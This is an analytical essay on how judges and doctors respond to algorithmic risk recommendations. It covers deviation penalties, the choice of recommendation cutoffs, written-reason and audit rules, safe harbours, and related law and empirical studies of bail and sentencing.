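Moving the cutoff recovers little of the loss caused by a penalty on missed danger. A penalty (Delta_II) of 4 adds 0.0078 to the loss, and moving the cutoff recovers only 4 per cent of that. Even when the penalty grows without limit, the best cutoff recovers only a seventh of the added loss. The judge still follows advice to detain too readily when she receives it, and advice to release is now less informative because it covers a wider range of defendants.

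By comparison, raising the cutoff from the machine's 0.25 to 0.50 reduces the loss from 0.2520 to 0.1953 when Delta_II is 4. A designer who started with the machine's decisions would therefore get nearly all the benefit from this change, without knowing anything about deviation penalties.

Changing the cutoff works better for a penalty on needless caution, which does more damage to begin with. When this penalty, Delta_I, grows without limit and the cutoff is 0.50, the judge's loss is higher than the 0.375 she would incur without advice. Lowering the cutoff to 0.20 reduces her loss to 0.30. The machine then recommends release only for defendants who are very likely to be safe, so the judge does less harm by always obeying.

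If both penalties grow without limit, the judge follows every recommendation, and the best cutoff is 0.25. This is the only case in the table where the algorithm should recommend the decision it would make on its own.

Loss aversion produces both penalties at once, and their effects on the cutoff nearly cancel. With lambda = 2, the best cutoff is about 0.487 instead of the original 0.50, so the designer should recommend detention a little more often, although the larger penalty is on missed danger. Moving the cutoff reduces the loss by less than 0.001.

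Small penalties give the designer even less reason to move the cutoff. Without a penalty, the judge already uses the thresholds that the designer would choose for her, so a tiny shift in them affects only cases in which the designer is almost indifferent. At a Delta_II of zero, the best cutoff's rate of change is therefore zero. In the uniform example, a Delta_II of 0.1 moves the best cutoff from 0.50 to 0.50005, and a Delta_II of 1 moves it to 0.503. Proposition 7, as stated in the January 2024 version, implies a positive rate at zero because its proof treats two effects that cancel as pushing in the same direction.

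For a small Delta_II, the designer should recommend detention less often if doing so leaves fewer close calls among the defendants still recommended for detention. This condition holds in the uniform example and seems likely to hold in most courts, but it depends on how the judge's estimates are distributed. McLaughlin and Spiess mention unusual cases in which the best cutoff moves the other way.

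### What the designer would have to know

A designer who adjusts the cutoff for a penalty needs to know roughly how large the penalty is. She might raise the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.571 because she thinks judges always follow advice to detain. If Delta_II is only 4, this raises the loss from 0.1953 to 0.1971. If the true penalty is instead a Delta_I of 4, the loss rises from 0.2578 to 0.2832, an increase over five times as large as the reduction she would have achieved if she had been right.

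Neither the Kentucky data nor the experiments with mock jurors provide such an estimate.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) propose a way to design advice without identifying the penalty. They treat a recommendation somewhat like a treatment offered in a medical trial, which some patients accept and others refuse. Their method relies on how people respond to advice, so the designer doesn't need to know whether people act out of fear, trust or habit. The designer can then recommend caution where it improves the decisions that the advice would change.

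This requires data on how people respond, and their responses may change when the rule does. In the uniform example, a judge's threshold after advice to release is 0.8125 if the machine's cutoff is 0.25, but 0.625 if the cutoff is 0.50. A court that measured her responses under the first rule and assumed they would stay the same under the second would overestimate how many people she would release.

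The judge also has to know that the rule has changed. Suppose she always follows advice to detain, and the designer raises the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.571 without telling her. After advice to release, she continues to release defendants with H up to 0.625, although that advice now covers riskier people. The loss becomes 0.2200, slightly higher than if the designer had kept the cutoff at 0.50. With Delta_II = 4, the best shift is so small that it hardly matters whether she knows about it.

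McLaughlin and Spiess concentrate on rules with a single cutoff because judges can interpret them more easily, although a more complicated rule could sometimes do better.

The best cutoff also depends on whether the designer counts the judge's penalty as a harm in itself. If so, the best cutoff for Delta_II = 4 rises from 0.52 to 0.538, because advice to detain adds this harm whenever the judge rejects it and turns out to be wrong.

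### Advising what the machine would not do

If a defendant's M is 0.40, a machine deciding alone would put his risk at 40 per cent and detain him, but the best rule for advice recommends release. A judge who found this out might feel that the designer had misled her. If the defendant went on to commit a crime, his victim might ask why the county's software had recommended release when its own risk estimate didn't support it.

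One reply is that a recommendation's meaning depends on the rule that produces it. A judge who knows that the cutoff is 0.50 learns from "release" only that M is no higher than 0.50. She would learn the same thing from the label "group A", and the recommendation doesn't give her a false belief about the defendant.

This reply fails if the judge believes that the machine recommends whatever it would do itself. In the earlier example, with a cutoff of 0.50 and no penalties, this misreading raised the expected loss to 0.2656. The loss would be 0.2344 if the designer used the 0.25 cutoff that the judge assumes. A designer who knew about the judge's mistake could do better by secretly setting the cutoff at about 0.34, for a loss of 0.217. That improvement would depend on keeping the judge misinformed, which makes the charge of deception much harder to answer. Explaining the rule and using 0.50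 would lower the loss to 0.1875, so in this example openness also leads to the best decisions.

The reply is less convincing when the penalty comes from blame. A judge has reason to fear rejecting advice to detain only if other people read that advice as what she should have done. If everyone understood it as a rough message about M, she could explain her decision more easily, and the designer would have less reason to adjust the cutoff. The judge may have been trained on the rule, but journalists and voters have not. They would take "release" at face value, and a designer who recommended it more often would have to be ready to defend that choice after a serious crime.

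## Rules for overriding, and when the pull of advice helps

McLaughlin and Spiess's result that deviation penalties never improve decisions assumes that the judge starts out weighing mistaken releases and needless detentions correctly. But only the mistaken releases make the news, so many judges may be too cautious before they see any advice. Some recommendation dependence could improve those judges' decisions.

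### When the judge is already too cautious

Suppose society considers a missed danger three times as bad as needless caution, so the threshold for detention should be a risk of 0.25. Fear of headlines makes a judge act as though a missed danger were six times as bad, which lowers her threshold to 1/(1 + 6), or about 0.143. She detains a defendant with a 20 per cent risk because, by her weighting, the expected harm is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2, if she releases him and 0.8 if she detains him. By society's weighting, the expected harm of releasing him is 0.6, which is less than the 0.8 from detaining him.

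Now suppose an algorithm recommends release, and following it gives her cover worth 3, which exactly cancels her excess fear. A missed danger now feels like a loss of 3 instead of 6, so her threshold rises to 0.25 and she releases him.

McLaughlin and Spiess mention this possibility as an extension of their model. They add that closer adherence may still mean that some of the decision-maker's private information goes unused. This doesn't happen with the right amount of cover, because the judge still considers everything she knows and compares the risk with the right threshold. But if she has too much cover, she releases people she believes are dangerous.

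The uniform example shows where cover starts to do harm. The machine's cutoff is 0.50, and the losses are society's, with costs of 1 and 3:

| Cover after advice to release | Judge's threshold after that advice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.1990 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.1932 |
| 4.2 | 0.357 | 0.1990 |
| 5.5 | 0.667 | 0.2800 |

Without cover, the threshold is below 0.25. Cover of 4.2 moves it the same distance above 0.25, and the loss is the same as with no cover. Cover above 4.2 leads to a larger loss than having none.

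Cover also leaves the judge's threshold at 0.143 for defendants whom the algorithm recommends detaining. That threshold falls to 0.10 if she also feels a penalty of 3 for releasing someone dangerous against advice. With that penalty and cover of 3, the expected loss is 0.1988, almost the same as with neither, because the harm from cautious advice nearly cancels the help from lenient advice.

Economists call this a problem of the second best, after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. If one distortion has to stay, removing another can make things worse. A county that kept its recommendations confidential to spare judges from blame would also prevent them from defending a decision by pointing to the recommendation.

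*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes a case in Virginia where risk scores may have usefully shielded judges from blame for leniency. In 2001, the state introduced a risk tool for people convicted of sex offences. A high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent, and no score lowered it. Yet sentences for rape became shorter on average. In interviews, many judges said they face larger consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for holding someone who would not have reoffended. The paper suggests that a low score gave judges political protection, and calls this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes while on temporary release featured in attack advertisements in the 1988 presidential campaign.

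The data can't confirm this explanation. Judges may instead have concluded that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, although the tool ranked offenders without giving reoffending rates. It is also unclear whether shorter sentences were an improvement, since the state's sentencing commission had wanted longer ones for this group. Similarly, Albright found that lenient recommendations made judges in Kentucky more lenient, but we don't know whether those judges had been too cautious to begin with.

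### What judges' overrides are worth

Following a risk score too closely does harm when it stops a judge from using good private information. But if her overrides are usually mistakes, a penalty that discourages them may help.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied overrides by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges received scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

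Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. Comparing misconduct rates alone would confuse skill with leniency, because a judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct.

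Some of those defendants had been detained, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this by relying on the near-random assignment of cases to judges within each shift and period. For each score cutoff, they plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the share of defendants below the cutoff whom the judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. Many judges already released nearly all of these defendants, so the line did not have to extend far.

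An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 points), and the other 10 per cent did better. About 69 per cent did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants, though this estimate is much less certain (standard error 14.1 points). On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent.

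The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, of whom 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested again. Angelova and colleagues estimate that if the judges had released everyone, this rate would have fallen to 14.7 per cent. The total number who did either would still have risen, from about 13 to about 15 out of every 100 defendants, because 17 more people would have been free.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to factors like mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. The differences in performance also persisted. A judge who did 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases could be expected to do about 0.7 points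 worse in the second.

Judges also reacted to events that had almost no bearing on the defendant's case. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, a judge's release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The weaker judges accounted for the fall, and the stronger ones showed no detectable change. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a vivid event. The event could have raised the judges' estimates of risk or their fear of releasing someone dangerous, and release rates alone don't show which.

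The 90 per cent figure may not apply everywhere. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. A judge who hears more from the defendant and a lawyer may have better private information. The estimates for individual judges are also too noisy to show reliably which ones should be trusted to override. Because the method holds the release rate fixed, it tests how well judges rank defendants by risk, not whether they release the right number.

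The method also assumes that a judge uses the same threshold for every defendant. If she fears blame more with some kinds of defendant than with others, she may detain the safer of two people and look unskilled even though she knew which was riskier. Angelova and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

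### A penalty for overconfident judges

A judge who knows that her judgement is poor will follow a better algorithm without being pushed. Overrides that do worse than the algorithm therefore suggest that many judges overestimate their own judgement, and a penalty for deviating from the algorithm can partly correct for this.

Suppose that half of defendants are dangerous, that each type of error counts as a loss of 1, and that the machine is right 75 per cent of the time. Judge Davis is right 90 per cent of the time and knows it. Judge Evans is right 60 per cent of the time but thinks the figure is 80 per cent. Each judge's errors are independent of the machine's.

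When Evans believes a defendant is harmless and the machine recommends detention, she puts his risk at 43 per cent and releases him, although the true risk is 67 per cent. A penalty above one third lowers her threshold below 43 per cent, so she detains him. In the same situation, Davis correctly puts the risk at 25 per cent, and only a penalty above 2 changes her decision. The figures are the same when the machine recommends release.

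| Penalty for either error against advice | Davis's expected loss | Evans's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If nine judges in ten are like Evans, the average loss is 0.37 without a penalty, 0.235 with a penalty of 1 and 0.25 with a penalty of 3. A moderate penalty works best because it deters doubtful overrides but not confident ones. The penalty would fail if Evans were as confident as Davis, because both would respond to every penalty in the same way, and a court would have to either tolerate Evans's mistakes or lose Davis's knowledge.

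### Overrides for reasons other than risk

Angelova and colleagues could evaluate bail decisions by misconduct alone because the law in the city they studied allows judges to consider nothing else. Sentencing judges may also consider punishment, rehabilitation and how much the offender was to blame. An override at sentencing that looks like a mistake about risk may be based on one of these considerations.

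Stevenson and Doleac found this in Virginia's risk tool for people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences. The tool gave young people high scores because age strongly predicts reoffending, but judges continued their long practice of treating youth as a reason for leniency. After the state adopted the tool, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentence lengths rose by 12 per cent. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 per cent.

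In the model, a judge who considers needless imprisonment twice as bad for a young person has a c_I of 2 and a threshold of 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40, so she would keep a 20-year-old with a 35 per cent risk out of prison. A tool that assumes a c_I of 1 would not recommend leniency for him. If she felt an extra penalty of 3 for missing a danger after going against the tool's advice, her threshold would fall to 2/8, or 0.25, and she would send him to prison. Her estimate of his risk might be the same as the tool's, in which case the penalty would stop her from acting on her view of what young people deserve, not on private information.

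Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending. One reason may be that judges were lenient towards the young, and so did not imprison some of the people most likely to reoffend. Another may be that reoffending is hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, their own models explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in who reoffended, although they still separated higher-risk groups from lower-risk ones.

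Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the paper, concludes that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people. Whether Virginia's judges overrode it too often depends on how one weighs those two results. The case for discouraging overrides is stronger in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law sets the aim.

### Written reasons

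The most common override rule requires decision-makers to explain their overrides. The effort of explaining works like the flat penalty d. If that effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.2, then with the usual losses of 1 and 3, the threshold falls to 0.20 after advice to detain and rises to 0.30 after advice to release.

A rule can also require reasons in one direction only. If the judge who feels a missed danger as a loss of 6 had to explain each detention that looked needless, and felt each explanation as a loss of 0.75, her threshold after lenient advice would return to (1 + 0.75)/7, or 0.25. Kentucky had such a rule, but its judges could satisfy it in a few words, so the loss was probably far smaller.

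Under Virginia's rules, a recommendation can remove a burden on the judge instead of adding one. A judge there who sentences outside the guidelines must justify it in writing. When the tool rates a nonviolent offender as low risk, the range that needs no justification expands to include alternatives to jail or prison. Suppose the guidelines recommend prison and the burden of writing an explanation is 0.2. The judge's threshold for imprisonment is 0.20 without the low-risk rating and 0.25 with it. She can still choose prison without explaining herself, so the rule doesn't raise her threshold above 0.25.

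The disadvantage is that a judge can also ignore the recommendation without penalty, as Virginia's judges often did. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that risk assessment is unlikely to bring about reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from its recommendations.

Written reasons may also protect the person who gives them. Suppose a judge feels a penalty of 2 for releasing someone dangerous against advice, which gives a threshold of 1/6, or 0.167. If recording a reason cuts that penalty to 1 but takes effort worth 0.1, the threshold becomes (1 − 0.1)/(4 + 1), or 0.18. She is then slightly freer to depart from the advice, despite the added effort. If she had to write an explanation that gave her no protection, she would be less free to depart from it.

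A court that wanted judges to think through their decisions without pressure to follow the score could require reasons in every case. Release and detention would then take the same effort to justify, so the effort would not favor either one. But this would take much more time, and judges who make a decision every few minutes would soon write the same sentence on every form.

### Audits

An audit gives judges and doctors more reason to avoid errors when it leads to criticism or discipline. Its effect on the threshold depends on which decisions the auditors examine.

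Suppose a judge loses 2 whenever auditors find that she released someone who then offended. If the auditors review all decisions that depart from advice, and only those, she faces a Delta_II of 2, and her threshold after advice to detain falls to 0.167. Her threshold after advice to release stays at 0.25, because needless detentions remain hidden. This audit creates recommendation dependence even if the auditors are fair.

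If reviewers instead check a random quarter of all decisions, the expected loss from a mistaken release rises by 0.5 whatever the algorithm recommended, so the judge's threshold is always 1/(1 + 3.5), or 0.222. Random audits stop her threshold from depending on the advice, but they also make her more cautious in general because they catch only mistaken releases.

| Rule | Threshold after advice to detain | Threshold after advice to release |
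|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reasons for any departure (d = 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Reasons for every decision | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Audit of every departure | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| Audit of a random quarter of decisions | 0.222 | 0.222 |

To keep the threshold at 0.25, an audit would have to add to both error costs in proportion, for example 0.2 for needless caution and 0.6 for a missed danger. Auditors can't identify individual needless detentions, but they could estimate the number in a group of similar cases, using methods like those of Angelova and colleagues. These estimates are noisy for individual judges, so they are better for giving feedback to a whole court than for disciplining one judge.

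An audit could also assess a judge's reasoning without the auditors knowing the outcome. The judge would then have to worry only about making a poorly supported decision, not about bad luck. For this to work, the auditors must also not treat disagreement with the algorithm as evidence of poor reasoning. In Virginia, compliance with the guidelines became a formal part of judges' reappointment reviews in 2009. A review of that kind can reward judges for following the guidelines even when they have good reasons to depart from them.

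### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. A legislature could use one to protect doctors who follow an algorithm, doctors who record good reasons for departing from it, or both.

When the software recommended a test, fear of a lawsuit lowered Dr Clarke's threshold for testing from 2 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Suppose that when the software recommends no test, protection for following its advice would halve her original loss from a missed heart attack.

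| Safe harbour | Threshold after advice to test | Threshold after advice not to test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 2% |
| For following the advice | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| For departing with recorded reasons | 2% | 2% |
| Both | 2% | 3.9% |

A rule that protects doctors who follow the advice widens the gap between the two thresholds. Dr Clarke would still test the man whose risk she put at 1.5 per cent, and she might now send home a patient at 3 per cent whom she believed she should test. A rule that protects doctors who give reasons for departing from the advice removes the penalty for overriding without shielding those who follow it, so she would treat both patients according to her own estimate and the original costs.

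If Dr Clarke were too cautious from the start, legal protection for following advice not to test could help, just as cover helped the frightened judge. But it would also protect her when she followed advice she knew was wrong. A legislature could limit this by not protecting doctors who ignore clear evidence against the advice.

What counts as a recorded reason would matter too. If a few stock words were enough, doctors would have little incentive to examine the patient more carefully. If a court could decide years later that the reason was not good enough, doctors might not feel protected at all. The mock-juror experiments suggest that visible care already reduces blame somewhat, but nobody has tested whether a promise of protection changes what doctors do.

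### What current law requires

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, at sentencing, but barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge who considers a score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn about the tool's limits, including that it identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals.

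The judge must explain her sentence whether or not she follows the score, so the duty to explain should not favour following it. The duty also makes the score less useful as protection from blame, because she can't officially give it as her reason for the sentence. But the score remains in the file, and it could still embarrass her if she is lenient towards someone rated as dangerous.

Kentucky's statute, KRS 431.066, requires courts to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. But the court decides how much risk a defendant poses, after considering the assessment and other factors, so a judge who finds a defendant with a low score dangerous can still lawfully require money bail. This lets judges use information that the score doesn't include, but it also lets them require bail to avoid blame.

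Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including some in policing and the courts, and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

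In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software's advice. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration excluded software that gives a specific instruction or a risk score for a specific disease. In January 2026, the agency relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

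Article 14 and the FDA's rules mainly address mistaken belief. They would help a doctor who trusts a score because she doesn't understand it. But Dr Clarke understood the score and was free to overrule it. She ordered the test only because she feared a lawsuit. Neither set of rules protects someone who reasonably overrides an algorithm and turns out to be wrong. Any protection has to come from malpractice law, employers, voters and the press, so they largely determine how severe the penalty is.

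### Whose losses count

Every claim that a judge is too cautious assumes a correct ratio for weighing the two errors. In the opening example, society's ratio was three to one and the judge's was six to one. If six to one is right, her original threshold of 0.143 was also right, and the protection from blame that raised it to 0.25 led her to release people she should have detained.

A legislature has a good claim to set the ratio because it answers to the whole state, can decide before any particular crime is in the news, and can apply the same standard to every defendant. Without a common standard, a defendant's freedom depends heavily on which judge hears the case. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' estimated release rates ranged from just above 70 per cent to over 95 per cent, even though they received cases almost at random.

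But legislatures rarely state how many needless detentions they would accept to prevent one crime. They may tell judges by law to protect the public and to release most defendants, and let an agency or a software company choose the cutoff. A judge who rejects that cutoff may be disagreeing with an official nobody elected. She may also have good reasons to vary this trade-off for some defendants, as Virginia's judges did for young people. Elected judges can also argue that their voters share their caution.

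Voters' reactions are an unreliable guide to the right ratio, though, because voters hear about one kind of error far more than the other. Someone who reads about every mistaken release but no needless detentions might favour six to one, then change her mind after seeing how many people lost jobs or homes while needlessly detained before trial. Needless detention harms defendants, who usually have the least influence over the cutoff.

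People also disagree about whether the decision-maker's own suffering should count. It does not count in McLaughlin and Spiess's main model. If it should, avoiding a recommendation could be worthwhile even if doing so never changed a decision, because it would spare the judge some blame.

Legal exposure is partly a transfer of money. If a doctor's insurer pays a patient $500,000, the patient receives most of what the insurer loses, so it would be a mistake to count the whole sum as a social loss. Lawyers' fees, months of worry and a damaged career are harder to dismiss as transfers. Hospitals also have practical reasons to care about them, since a frightened doctor may leave the profession.

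Including this suffering can change which decision looks right. Under the original losses, Judge Brown's defendant had an expected loss of 0.6 if released and 0.8 if detained. Brown's expected distress adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the expected loss from release, raising it to 1.0. If his distress counts in full, Brown should detain the man.

Few people would think that justifies detaining the man. A defendant shouldn't lose his freedom because his judge fears criticism, and a more anxious judge shouldn't have a stronger case for jailing him. Brown's distress is easier to accept as a reason to change the rules about blame, so that he can release the man without fearing for his job.
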